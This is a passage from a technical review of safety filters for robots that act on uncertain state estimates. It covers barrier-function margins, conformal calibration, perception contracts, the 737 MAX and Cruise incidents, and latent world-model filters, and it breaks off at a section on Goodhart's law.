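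The second figure is slightly above 0.2, so the theorem did not strictly cover the successful run. The Segway was probably safe because a worst-case margin is usually larger than a particular case needs. The slope estimates may also be too low, because Dean and colleagues compared neighbouring points on a grid, which can miss the steepest place between two points but can never overstate it. The simulation shows that the margin helps, but an engineer who wanted a formal guarantee would have to prove bounds on both the slopes and the estimation error.

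### Unknown bounds and weak motors

Later work relaxes one or another of these requirements. Nobody may know ε when designing the filter, for example. Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, build a margin that doesn't contain it:

F(x̂) + G(x̂)·u + αh(x̂) ≥ γ₁|G(x̂)| + γ₂|G(x̂)|²,

where the designer chooses the positive constants γ₁ and γ₂. They treat an error in the estimate as an error in the control input. A controller that reads x̂ instead of x issues a slightly wrong command, and if the command is wrong by at most d, the margin's rate of change suffers by at most |G|·d. The γ₁ term cancels this loss entirely as long as d is no larger than γ₁. For larger errors, the γ₂ term limits the damage, and the true margin stays above

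−(d − γ₁)² / (4γ₂α).

In the cart example, setting γ₁ = γ₂ = 0.25 makes the right-hand side of the condition 0.5, so the filter is the same as before. An error of 0.8 metres makes the command wrong by 0.8, and the formula gives a margin of at least −(0.55)²/1 = −0.3025. The cart settles at −0.3, which is within this bound. Under the previous theorem this was simply a failure, but the new theorem limits how far the cart can cross the original line. It guarantees no crossing only for errors up to 0.25 metres, although the cart actually doesn't cross for errors up to 0.5.

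When inputs are unlimited, a filter of this kind exists wherever an ordinary barrier function does, which is not true of the measurement-robust condition. But the designer still needs a bound on the error to determine which set the filter protects. Nanayakkara and colleagues also show that too large a margin can keep a robot from doing its task. In their simulation, a wheeled robot had to follow a winding path without leaving a corridor, and its estimated state always looked safer than its true state. At an error setting of 0.1, the standard filter let the robot leave the corridor. With γ₁ = γ₂ = 2 at the same setting, the robot stayed near the middle and did not follow the path. Raising the constants further can reduce robustness, because it makes the controller react too strongly to small changes in the estimate.

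The input a filter computes may exceed what real motors can deliver. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) handles this with a backup controller, a simple routine already shown to keep the system inside a small safe region. At each instant, the filter predicts where the backup controller would take the estimated state over the next few seconds. It surrounds the predicted path with a tube wide enough to contain the true path, and requires the whole tube to stay safe and to end inside the small region. Every estimate that passes this test has a permitted input, because the backup controller supplies one.

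This result requires bounded sensor noise, a known bound on the estimation error over time, an exact model of the system's motion, and a backup controller that tolerates the error. In the general case, the width of the tube grows exponentially with the length of the prediction. If the growth rate is 1 per second, an error of 0.02 becomes 0.4 after three seconds. A wide tube rules out states from which the system could have recovered.

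The method's main demonstration is a simulated spacecraft that must not rotate faster than 0.1 radians per second. A standard backup filter, which treated the estimate as exact, let the true rotation exceed the limit. The new filter kept the rotation below the limit with the same weak thrusters. However, the example assumes its error bound, which is that the error starts at no more than 0.02 radians per second and decays towards 0.003.

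### Learning the margin

Rober and colleagues start from how existing filters fail when a robot has to get round an obstacle. If the filter tests every possible state, the robot tends to dither in front of the obstacle, for the same reason as the robot at the pillar. The robot does get past with a filter that tests only the estimate and subtracts a margin, but it collides more often as the estimation error grows.

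The compromise takes the worst case of F + αh over all possible states but evaluates G only at the estimate. This drops the L_G·ε·|u| correction from the derivation above, so the method can fail only when the control's true effect is worse than its estimated effect. After the filter chooses an action, a further calculation bounds how much worse the true effect can be. The action is certified if it satisfies the condition by more than that bound.

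They then trained a neural network to replace the worst-case calculation. The network first learned to imitate that calculation, then trained further on simulated runs to shrink the margin wherever the robot had room to spare. The learned version has no formal guarantee. Both versions assume a known bound on the error in each coordinate.

The table shows results for a simulated quadrotor flying past an obstacle, with 1,000 runs per filter and the error parameter set to 0.3. The robust barrier filters come from Nanayakkara and colleagues.

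| Filter | Unsafe runs (%) | Runs that ran out of time (%) | Computation per step (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard barrier | 17.7 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Robust barrier, γ₁ = γ₂ = 0.2 | 15.5 | 0 | 0.51 |
| Robust barrier, γ₁ = γ₂ = 1 | 3.8 | 0 | 0.59 |
| Test of every possible state | 0 | 2.0 | 45.28 |
| Worst case for F + αh only | 0 | 0 | 2.27 |
| Learned margin | 0 | 0 | 0.57 |

The uncertified filter did as well as any other and needed almost no extra computation. This is good evidence that it handles errors like those in training, which were constant offsets within a known range, but weak evidence that it handles other errors.

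The four-legged robot that had collided under a standard filter completed all ten runs safely with the learned filter, compared with seven out of ten with the standard one. Ten runs each is too few to rule out chance. The robot underestimated the distance it had travelled by up to 18 percent, and the experimenters added a sideways bias of 15 centimetres. They set the learned filter's error bound to cover both errors, which they knew because a motion-capture system tracked the robot and they had added the bias themselves.

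### Where the bound comes from

In simple cases, an engineer can derive ε. Suppose the cart's estimator predicts from the known motor speed and continually corrects itself towards a noisy distance reading, at a rate proportional to the disagreement. If the noise never exceeds v and the initial error is at most e₀, the error at time t is at most

e₀·e^(−lt) + v(1 − e^(−lt)),

where l is the strength of the correction. This is the one-dimensional case of a formula in *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions*. The initial error dies away and the bound approaches v. So ε has been proved from v, and somebody now has to know v. A sensor with a constant bias of 0.8 metres satisfies the formula only if v is at least 0.8.

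A neural network that reads camera images has no data sheet to supply v. Dean and colleagues note that the theory of machine learning mostly concerns average error, while a safety proof needs a bound at every state. They work with a simplified bound in which the error at x is at most

Kr + σ/√n,

where n is the number of training examples within a distance r of x, σ reflects the noise in the training labels, and K reflects how quickly the quantity being learned varies. If σ = 1 and Kr = 0.1, an error below 0.2 takes more than 100 examples near x, and an error below 0.15 takes more than 400. Training data should therefore be densest where the filter can tolerate the least error, which is a different rule from collecting whatever an ordinary day's driving provides. The rule applies only to learning methods that obey a bound of this form, and Dean and colleagues leave better bounds for other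 methods to future work.

A *perception contract* instead starts from how much estimation error the safety proof allows. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) defines it as a map M that assigns to each true state x a set M(x) of permitted estimates. The map must meet two conditions. Conformance requires M(x) to contain every estimate that the real perception module outputs in state x, in any of the environments considered, so that M over-approximates the module. Correctness requires the next state to still be in the safe set if the controller receives any estimate in M(x), which keeps M tight enough for the proof.

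For the cart with ε = 0.5, M(x) is the interval from x − 0.5 to x + 0.5. In general, M(x) can be lopsided and vary from state to state, so a lane-keeping contract can allow a large error in the middle of the lane and very little near its edge.

Miao and colleagues cite earlier work that used contracts to verify a vision-based lane-keeping system, the automated landing of a drone and a formation flight. For lane keeping, the researchers fitted M to data as a set of linear pieces and used program analysis to prove that a car whose perception satisfies M stays in its lane. They could check whether perception satisfied M only on recorded data, because the link from lighting, road and weather through a camera to a neural network's output was too complex to analyse. The proof rigorously covers the part of the system that engineers understand, and the contract specifies exactly what the proof assumes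 about the rest.

Miao and colleagues use contracts while the car is driving, when the true state is unknown. They reverse the map to find which true states could have produced a given estimate. Their program picks the riskiest of those states and steers as if the car were in that state. They prove that this keeps the car safe if conformance holds and if any action that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one.

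They tested the correction in a driving simulator with 54 combinations of road, weather and controller. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all 54. With real perception networks, it left its lane or hit the car ahead in the 45 combinations with fog and rain. The correction made 33 of the 45 safe, and on average the car took only 2.8 percent longer to finish. They found from the logs that conformance had failed in the other 12, meaning the true state was not among those the program had considered.

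On held-out data, the learned reverse map contained the true state 91.2 percent of the time, but the theorem requires this at every step. If steps were independent, the map would contain the true state for ten steps in a row only about 40 percent of the time. Steps aren't independent, and most lapses do no harm, so these percentages don't measure how often the system crashes.

A weaker kind of guarantee allows for the premise being false and includes an estimate of how likely it is to be true. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) describe a perception module by ranges of error probabilities instead of a hard bound. Verification finds the lowest probability of safety over all the ranges. Validation then uses data from the place of deployment to calculate a confidence that the error probabilities there fall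 inside the ranges. Together they guarantee, with the confidence calculated in validation, that the system is safe with at least the probability found in verification.

If the confidence is 95 percent and the probability of safety is 99 percent, the chance that both the model fits the site and the system stays safe is at least 0.95 × 0.99, or about 94 percent. The guarantee does not cover the 5 percent of cases in which the site lies outside the ranges. Engineers can address a low confidence by collecting more data from the site, and a low probability of safety by using a better controller or camera.

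### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* is the most popular way to get an error bound from data. An engineer collects n calibration cases in which the true state is known, measures the estimation error in each and sorts the errors by size. For a permitted miss rate a, the bound is the k-th smallest error, where k is (n + 1)(1 − a) rounded up. With 99 cases and a miss rate of 5 percent, k is 95. The error in a new case then has at most a 5 percent chance of exceeding the 95th smallest calibration error.

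The proof assumes *exchangeability*, which means that shuffling the calibration cases and the new case together would not change their joint distribution. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it is among the 95 smallest at least 95 percent of the time, regardless of how the estimator works. Yang, Pappas and colleagues (2023) applied the method to learned state estimates in *Safe Perception-Based Control Under Stochastic Sensor Uncertainty Using Conformal Prediction*, and others have since used such thresholds for filters that run on latent states.

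The guarantee is weaker than the ε in a barrier proof, even when exchangeability holds. It averages over cases, so an estimator that is accurate in sunshine and always wrong in fog can meet a 5 percent miss rate if fog is rare enough. It also applies to one reading at a time. At that rate, a robot that takes ten readings a second would average about 30 misses a minute. An engineer can fix the second problem by treating a whole run as one case and recording the largest error in it. The threshold then covers every reading of a new run with 95 percent probability, but each calibration case requires an entire run, and the threshold is usually larger.

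### How a filter changes its own data

Exchangeability is plausible when outside factors determine which cases come up. But a safety filter influences which states the system visits, and the estimation error often depends on the state, so exchangeability may not hold.

Suppose the camera overestimates the cart's distance from the line by 0.1 metres when the cart is more than half a metre away, and by 0.8 metres when it is closer, because of glare from the paint. An engineer calibrates the camera on trips with a cautious driver who never goes within half a metre of the line. Every recorded error is 0.1 metres, so the threshold is 0.1, which is correct for trips like those. The engineer then installs the filter with ε = 0.1 and hands the cart to a controller that drives at the filter's limit. The cart enters the glare after about two seconds, crosses the line half a second later and settles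 0.7 metres past it.

The engineer can try to fix this by recalibrating on the new trips, which raises ε to 0.8. The filter then stops the cart 0.7 metres short of the line, outside the glare, so every new error is 0.1 again. If the engineer recalibrates on this latest data, ε goes back to 0.1 and the cart crosses the line again.

| ε in the filter (m) | Where the cart settles | Errors the trips record (m) |
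|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7 m past the line | 0.1, then 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 m short of the line | 0.1 only |

Each threshold is properly calculated from real data, but it turns out wrong because installing it changes which states the cart visits. Data collected during cautious operation understates the error that the system will meet when it operates less cautiously, and a filter exists partly to allow less caution. Miao and colleagues also trained their reverse map on data from a safe controller. They don't report whether this contributed to the 12 failures, but such data would contain few states in which a car is close to danger.

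One of several fixes is to keep all the old data and never lower ε. In the cart example, this breaks the cycle at 0.8. It works because the cart happened to drive into the glare once, in a place where crossing a line did no lasting damage.

A more general approach is to validate the system in closed loop. The engineer fixes every part of the system, including ε, before collecting new runs. If test runs and deployment runs start from the same distribution of conditions, whole runs are exchangeable, because the same filter shapes all of them. The engineer can then count accidents directly, without measuring the estimation error. After 299 runs without an accident, the engineer can be 95 percent confident that the accident rate is below 1 percent. This approach is hard to use when accidents are dangerous and the required rate is low, because it takes many runs and each one risks an accident.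 Any change to the planner or filter also means starting the count again.

The system can also adjust the threshold during operation. In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, Gibbs and Candès (2021) raise it after each miss and lower it slightly after each success. Over time the miss rate approaches the target for any data, even if the data aren't exchangeable. However, the system has to learn the true state soon after each estimate, which a robot without motion capture often can't do. The guarantee also covers only the long-run average, so a miss rate of 5 percent over 1,000 steps allows 50 misses in a row, and for the cart those could be the 50 steps nearest the line.

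A bound that holds at every state, like the one Dean and colleagues ask for, doesn't have this problem, because it applies whichever states the filter visits. Obtaining one requires dense data from everywhere the system might go, including places people would rather not send it.

### Two protective functions that acted on false estimates

The Boeing 737 MAX and the Cruise robotaxi each had an automatic function that was meant to reduce danger and acted on an estimate. In both cases, people were hurt when the estimate was wrong. Neither system had a barrier certificate.

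Boeing's MCAS function pushed the aircraft's nose down when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, appeared too high. It read only one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, the left sensor read about 21 degrees higher than the right one. In its final report, Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (2019) traced the offset to a sensor that a repair shop had miscalibrated. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the crew tried to raise it, and all 189 people on board died. In March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after MCAS acted on another false reading, killing 157. According to the preliminary report by Ethiopia's accident investigators, one sensor read 74.5 degrees and the other 15.3.

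These errors were far larger than any a designer would allow for in ε. A margin of 21 degrees would have made MCAS useless, because it would have stayed idle at the angles it was meant to prevent. Unlike the cart, MCAS also had no safe direction in which to err, because pushing the nose down without cause is itself dangerous.

The repair added a check on the assumed error bound. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's (2020) review of the aircraft's return to service, the new software compares the two sensors and disables MCAS for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. If each sensor is within ε of the truth, the two can differ by at most 2ε, so a larger difference proves that the bound has failed for at least one of them. Agreement does not prove that the bound holds, because both sensors could be wrong by the same amount, more than ε.

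On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked but struck her and stopped. It then pulled over to the side of the road with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated for Cruise and published its report in January 2024, together with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. They found that the software had classified the collision as a side impact. Cruise had programmed the car to pull over after a side impact because it considered getting out of traffic safer.

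No bound on position error would have stopped the Cruise car from moving with a woman underneath it. Its position estimate was accurate to within a small distance, but it misclassified the collision as a side impact, and "within ε" has no obvious meaning for a category. Exponent found that a side camera had the woman's legs in view, but the software neither classified nor tracked them. A contract could have covered the case by listing "person under the car" among the true states compatible with the estimate "side impact", so that any permitted action had to be safe in both cases. Cruise recalled the software on 950 cars and changed it so that a car stays where it is after a collision of this kind.

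## Safety filters built on learned world models

The error bounds in the previous section applied to quantities such as distances and angles, so engineers could state them even when they couldn't prove them. Some hazards have no such quantity. A robot arm that handles a bottle of rice must not spill the rice, but nobody has a formula for spilling or a short list of numbers that describes the rice. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) introduced the *latent safety filter* for such tasks. The filter learns the state, the dynamics and the hazard from recorded data.

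### From camera images to a safety value

The recordings contain camera images, the robot's actions and a safety label for each image. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, explain that a person looks at each image and marks whether it shows a failure, because this is far easier than estimating how close the robot is to one. Engineers then train four components:

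- The encoder turns an image, often together with the model's previous prediction, into a latent state z.
- The latent dynamics predict the next latent state from z and an action.
- The failure classifier l(z) is positive for latent states from safe images and negative for those from images of failures.
- The safety value V(z) is the lowest value that l will reach from z onwards if the robot does its best to avoid failure.

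The safety value satisfies the recursion

V(z) = min{ l(z), max over actions of V(next z) }.

This is Hamilton–Jacobi reachability with latent states in place of true ones. The minimum makes a failure count whenever it happens, and the maximum corresponds to the robot always taking the safest action. Suppose a robot holds a mug that is tipping over, with l = 0.4, and every action leads to a spill with V = −0.5. The tipping mug has V = min{0.4, −0.5} = −0.5, although nothing has spilled yet. An upright mug with l = 0.6 has V = 0.6 if the robot can keep it upright.

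The recursion alone doesn't force that last value, because setting V = −0.5 for the upright mug also satisfies it. Researchers therefore solve a slightly different version,

V(z) = (1 − g)·l(z) + g·min{ l(z), max over actions of V(next z) },

with g just below 1. This version has only one solution, and it gives the upright mug 0.6.

While the robot is operating, the filter predicts the latent state that the proposed action would lead to. If V at that state is above a small threshold, the robot takes the action. Otherwise, the filter replaces it with the action that has the highest V.

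Latent states are too large for the standard grid method. In experiments discussed below, they contain 544 numbers for a simulated car and 1,536 for a robot arm. Reinforcement learning therefore approximates V from short runs inside the world model, called imagined futures, which typically last 16 to 30 steps. Each run starts from a recorded image and receives no new ones, so training V doesn't require the robot to spill anything. But any error in the dynamics or the classifier becomes part of V.

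Because every component is learned and the latent state has no named variables, there is no error bound like the ε in the previous section.

Nakamura and colleagues found that classifiers tend to jump from safe to unsafe at the edge of failure, so the value function V gives little information about which of two safe actions is safer. They also proved an upper limit on the slope of V that is proportional to the classifier's slope. This affects transfer because Lutkus and colleagues subtract a margin for model error that is proportional to the slope of the certifying function, and a classifier that is almost a step can make that margin too large to be useful.

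The other weakness is that training mostly uses the cautious actions of the filter's own fallback policy, so V is least accurate for the actions it has to evaluate, which are those that pursue the task. Nakamura and colleagues smoothed the classifier and added task actions to the training, which raised the rate of safe task completion on a real robot arm from 38 to 80 percent.

### A hazard missing from the recordings

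In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a world model on images of a simulated car that had to avoid a grey circle and a purple rectangle. The recordings didn't show what happens when the car enters the rectangle. When the model predicted the result of driving into it, the car in the predicted images disappeared from the rectangle and reappeared somewhere safe.

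One such prediction is enough to make the filter overestimate safety. If l is 0.5 just in front of the rectangle and V is 0.5 where the car reappears, the recursion gives V = 0.5 in front of the rectangle, even when the real car can no longer avoid it. Because the recursion takes a maximum over actions, it may also select the actions whose outcomes the model predicts to be safer than they are.

*Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026), which studied the same family of world models, offers a possible explanation. It found that long predictions drift towards latent states that are common in the training data, even as the predictions move further from what really happens. Such data often shows a car in the open but rarely or never shows one inside an obstacle.

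Seo and colleagues measured the effect in a simpler setting with one round obstacle, where they could compute the true safe set on a grid. The training data contained 1,000 runs by a careful expert and 50 random runs. The expert never entered a state from which a collision was unavoidable, so the model had little data from the region where the filter's accuracy matters most. The resulting filter classified 30 percent of the unsafe states as safe.

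Its fallback policy kept the car safe for 98 percent of all safe starting states, but for only 63 percent of 181 safe starting states in which the car was pointing at the obstacle. The overall rate was much higher because most starting states hardly needed a filter.

### Hazards missing from the images

More recordings can fill a gap in the training data, but they don't help if the sensor can't detect the hazard. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy distinguish two such problems. An *estimation gap* means the observations don't show whether the system is currently violating a safety rule. A *prediction gap* means they show a failure once it has happened but aren't enough to predict it reliably.

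In an experiment designed to create an estimation gap, a robot arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate, and a safety filter had to lift the pan before the wax overheated, defined as exceeding 72 °C. One filter used only a colour camera, and another also used an infrared camera. Over 20 trials each, the filter with infrared always lifted the pan, while the colour-only filter failed to lift it 85 percent of the time.

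When the colour-only filter failed, the cause was usually the action it substituted, not a late reaction. On average it took over at an infrared wax brightness of 0.59, well below the failure level of 0.75, although this varied a great deal between trials. But the substituted action usually left the pan on the hotplate. The filter's world model had not learned that lifting the pan prevents overheating, and in one test it predicted that lifting would lead to a failure.

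A simulation by Kim and colleagues shows how such a mistake can arise. A vehicle heats up inside a hot region, but colour images show the damage only after it leaves. The filter trained on these images learned to stop the vehicle inside the region, where it overheated without appearing burnt. When trained on infrared images, the filter learned to accelerate out of the region.

The experiment on the prediction gap used a robot arm to tilt an opaque bottle that was either empty or filled with rice. A spill is easy to see in a colour image, but before it happens, a full bottle looks the same as an empty one. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model gave a spill probability below 0.2 to over half of the action sequences that caused spills. A model that also used a touch sensor on the robot's finger did so for only one such sequence.

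Kim and colleagues also estimated how much of the uncertainty about the current safety label an observation removes. For the wax, the colour image removed 22 percent and the infrared image 80 percent. For the rice, the colour image removed 96 percent, so the camera detected spills well and the hard part was predicting them. Accuracy alone would have understated the wax problem, because a classifier using only the colour image was right 87 percent of the time.

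In both gaps, a fiber contains states that differ in safety, so no filter that reads only the latent state can resolve them. Better training can still help with part of the problem. Kim and colleagues trained another model that received only colour images but also had to reconstruct the infrared images. Its filter's fallback worked, lifting the pan in all 20 trials. But the colour images still contained little information about the temperature, so this filter took over earlier and at less consistent temperatures than the filter with infrared input.

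### A threshold for unfamiliar predictions

Seo and colleagues try to repair latent filters by counting a prediction as a failure when the model has no basis for it. They train several small networks, ten for the car, to predict the next latent state from the current one and an action. The networks should agree where there is plenty of training data. Each network outputs a probability distribution, and the disagreement u is the entropy of the average distribution minus the average entropy of the individual ones. If all the networks predict the same wide distribution, u is zero, so ordinary noise doesn't count as ignorance.

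They then replace the classifier's output l(z) with

min{ l(z), κ(ε − u) },

where κ is a positive constant and ε is a threshold. This is negative whenever the disagreement exceeds ε, so the recursion steers the robot away from unfamiliar predictions as well as known failures.

Conformal prediction sets ε from held-out runs of the same kind as the training data. For the car, Seo and colleagues used 500 such runs and found the 95th percentile of the disagreements in each. They then chose ε so that, with at least 95 percent probability, the 95th percentile in a new run of the same kind is below ε, which means that at most 5 percent of the run's steps count as unfamiliar.

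This guarantee limits false alarms, but it doesn't limit the chance of missing an unfamiliar danger, because the calibration data contain none. A detector that gave every transition the same score would meet the guarantee, but its threshold would equal that score, so it would never raise an alarm.

Raising ε also preserves the guarantee, because it can only reduce the number of alarms. When Seo and colleagues raised the calibrated threshold by 0.3 in a test where the car's recordings contained no failures, the share of unsafe states rated as safe rose from 5 to 56 percent. They also report that a stricter guarantee, under which no step in a familiar run may exceed ε, leads in practice to thresholds that miss more unfamiliar transitions.

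The method nevertheless worked well in experiments. With the round obstacle, the share of unsafe states rated as safe fell from 30 to 5 percent, and the success rate from the 181 difficult starts rose from 63 to 82 percent. However, the researchers used the car's true position during training to stop the filter from penalizing the unfamiliar but safe area outside the map. A filter trained only on real images wouldn't have that information.

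In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top one resting on the bottom one:

| Filter | Safe success (%) | Failure (%) | Ran out of time (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 41 | 1 |
| Ordinary latent filter | 68 | 30 | 1 |
| Filter with disagreement threshold | 72 | 20 | 8 |

The threshold prevented a third of the failures that still occurred with the ordinary filter. Seo and colleagues state that their statistical assurance covers only the detection component, and that the filter as a whole has no formal guarantee. They also note that predictions can be wrong even for familiar transitions.

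### Checking predictions against new images

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, constructed a case in which the model is wrong but the networks agree. They trained a world model on 1,500 runs of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in those runs. The networks' disagreement barely changed when the car entered the zone and stayed below the alarm threshold until the car crashed. A map of the disagreement over the whole area showed no noticeable difference between locations inside and outside the zone.

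All the networks had learned from recordings made at the normal speed, so they made the same wrong prediction. Their disagreement is calculated before the action takes effect, so it doesn't take into account what happens next.

An earlier method failed in the same test for a related reason. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) describes this method, which adapts the filter's threshold while the robot is running. According to Cao and Bansal, the method compares the safety value with the target used to train it. Both came from the same incorrect world model, and the comparison showed no error for several steps after the car entered the slippery zone.

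Cao and Bansal use new observations instead. At each step the filter has a latent state that the model predicted and one that the encoder computes from the new image. The distance between them is the prediction error. From recent errors, the filter sets a radius r around the next predicted latent state and uses the lowest safety value it can find within that radius:

V̄ = min{ V(z) : |z − predicted z| ≤ r }.

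When predictions are accurate, r is small and the filter barely changes. In the slippery zone, the prediction errors grew, V̄ fell, and the filter steered the car away in time.

The filter adjusts the radius after each step by adaptive conformal inference, the method by Gibbs and Candès. The radius also has an upper limit, set from calibration runs, so that the search doesn't stray into latent states that correspond to nothing real. The guarantee limits how often the prediction error exceeds the radius. With the settings that Cao and Bansal used for a simulated robot arm, the share of such steps in a run of T steps is, with 95 percent probability, at most

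0.2 + 0.1 + 17/T.

The 0.2 is the target miss rate, the 0.1 is the tolerance used to set the upper limit, and 17/T allows for the time the method takes to adjust. In a run of 100 steps, the error may exceed the radius up to 47 percent of the time. For 24 steps or fewer, the formula gives more than 100 percent, so it provides no guarantee.

The system produces both latent states in the comparison, so their agreement doesn't show that either matches the world. The encoder even receives the model's prediction as an input. If a colour camera doesn't reveal the temperature of the wax, the predicted and encoded states can agree closely while the wax overheats. The same thing happens in the system Mootz and colleagues constructed, in which a hidden coordinate grows.

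The filter also relies on V being correct within the radius, although V came from the same world model. Cao and Bansal say that their method is reactive and gives no formal safety guarantee. They add that their bound can fail if the calibration runs don't include the filter's recovery actions, because new runs would then not be exchangeable with the calibration runs.

Within these limits, the new images are valuable evidence. Cao and Bansal tested four filters in 480 runs on a real robot arm, replaying recorded action sequences for a task in which the arm throws a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the recording contained a sudden jerk, their filter and the one by Seo and colleagues prevented most of the failures, while the other two prevented few. When the filters received images ten steps old, Cao and Bansal's filter prevented twice as many failures as the next best. The old images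 looked familiar, so the networks agreed, but the model's predictions didn't match them.

The comparison between the two approaches changes when the filter's actions affect what happens next. In a simulation where a robot arm had to move a globe without knocking over a vase, Cao and Bansal changed the timing of the model's predictions or delayed the images. The disagreement filter had the fewest failures, but it often classified the arm's situation as unfamiliar and stopped it from finishing, and the arm completed the most runs with Cao and Bansal's own filter.

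### Calibrating on real hazards

A guarantee about hazards requires calibration data that contain hazards. For the rice bottle, Kim and colleagues collected 50 spills and set the threshold so that the filter would accept at most 12 percent of the action sequences that cause spills. The camera-only model had assigned many spills a low probability, so its filter could accept a sequence only if the predicted spill probability was below 0.02. With the touch sensor, the threshold was 0.24.

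Both filters then let through 14 percent of the pours from a full bottle, close to the target. With an empty bottle, where every pour is harmless, the filter with the touch sensor allowed 60 percent and the camera-only filter allowed 18 percent. Calibration had given the two filters about the same rate of spills, but the camera-only filter refused more harmless pours because its sensing was weaker.

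*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) extends this kind of guarantee to a whole filter with a backup action. In a simulated maze with a randomly placed block, a planner pushes a ball towards a goal. The ball's position and speed are known, but the block appears only in the camera images. An action counts as a hazard if it makes the ball hit a wall or the block, either right away or while braking afterwards. The filter checks each action, and if it rejects one, it brakes instead.

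A classifier gives each action a danger score, and the filter refuses actions that score at or above a threshold. Mootz and colleagues take one hazard from each of 598 held-out episodes and set the threshold at the eleventh-lowest score. If a new hazard is exchangeable with these, its chance of scoring below the threshold is at most 11/599, or about 1.8 percent, which is within their chosen limit of 2 percent. Braking from a recoverable state leads to another recoverable state, so the system can leave the recoverable states only if the filter accepts a hazard.

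This guarantee is about what happens to the ball, unlike a limit on false alarms or on the distance between latent states. The labels record actual contacts in the simulation, and the limit holds for any encoder and classifier, however poor.

The limit depends on new hazards resembling the calibration hazards. Mootz and colleagues collected those from random actions, while a planner chooses actions that it predicts will reach the goal. They leave an extension to planner actions for future work. Like the earlier conformal bounds on single readings, the limit applies to one hazard at a time.

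The rate at which a safety filter accepts hazards is an average over all kinds of hazard. One filter accepted 1.8 percent of hazards overall but 15 percent of those caused by the block. Walls caused enough of the hazards to keep the overall figure low.

### The price in refused actions

A filter can meet the 2 percent limit with any latent state, so encoders differ in how many safe actions they cause the filter to refuse. Wan and colleagues' inequality describes this trade-off between meeting the limit and allowing safe actions for two states that a gate can't tell apart. Mootz and colleagues measure it from recorded actions with safety labels.

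Each cell groups similar latent states and similar actions. The *overlap* is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a hazard. Suppose one cell contains 40 safe actions and no hazards, another contains 30 safe actions and one hazard, and a third contains 30 safe actions and 20 hazards. The overlap is 60 percent, because 60 of the 100 safe actions share a cell with a hazard. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse both mixed cells to avoid every hazard, so it refuses at least those 60 safe actions.

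The fiber defect can't be used for this comparison when the only safety labels are safe and unsafe. It takes its maximum value whenever at least one fiber contains both labels, whether this affects one safe action or nearly all of them.

Overlap depends on cell size. If the cells were small enough, every recorded action would have its own cell and the overlap would be zero, whatever the encoder had discarded. Overlap is therefore useful for comparing encoders at the same resolution. A trained classifier can do better than the overlap suggests because it can make distinctions within a cell.

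Mootz and colleagues compared three designs. In the first, the filter and the planner both use the latent state of an ordinary world model. In the second, the world model also learns to predict the safety labels during training. In the third, the world model is unchanged and the filter has a separate encoder trained only on safety labels.

| Measurement | Planner's latent state | World model trained with safety labels | Separate safety encoder |
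|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap (%) | 96–97 | 94–96 | 44–46 |
| Safe actions refused (%) | 30 | 32 | 16 |
| All hazards accepted (%) | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Block hazards accepted (%) | 15 | 12 | 3 |
| Goals reached by the planner (%) | 39 | 32 | 72 |

With twice as many cells, the overlap was 84 to 86 percent for the planner's latent state, 78 to 81 percent for the one trained with labels, and 37 percent for the separate encoder. The separate encoder had the lowest overlap at both resolutions.

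The block explains most of the difference. Mootz and colleagues created 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, which made the same action safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. The filter on the planner's latent state made the same decision for both scenes in every pair, refusing the action in 484 pairs and accepting it in 116. The block was visible in the images, but the planner's encoder had discarded it. The filter with the separate encoder made the right decision for both scenes in 86 percent of the pairs.

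Adding safety labels to the world model's training helped surprisingly little, with 10 percent of the pairs correct. This result may not generalize, because Mootz and colleagues trained that model only once, with one weighting of the safety labels, and ran all their tests in one maze.

Without a filter, the planner reached 72 percent of the reachable goals in tests, but 37 percent of all episodes ended with the ball hitting a wall and 11 percent with it hitting the block. With the filter that uses a separate safety encoder, the planner reached the same share of goals, and these collisions fell to 6 and 1 percent. With each of the other two filters, at most 1 percent of episodes ended with the ball hitting a wall, but in more than 60 percent of the episodes with a reachable goal, time ran out before the ball reached the goal or touched anything.

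## Goodhart's law for safety constraints

A safety filter uses the estimated margin h(x̂) as a proxy for the true margin h(x), such as a robot's distance from walls. Most discussions of Goodhart's law are about proxies that people try to maximize, such as exam scores. The estimated margin is almost always a constraint instead, so the robot pursues another objective, such as a short travel time, and only has to keep the estimated margin at or above zero.

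The basic model in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) has a regulator that permits only states whose measured value is at least a threshold c, and that optimizes harder by raising c. A safety filter keeps c fixed, and the optimization pressure comes instead from a planner that searches for better plans among those that pass the filter.

### Four varieties

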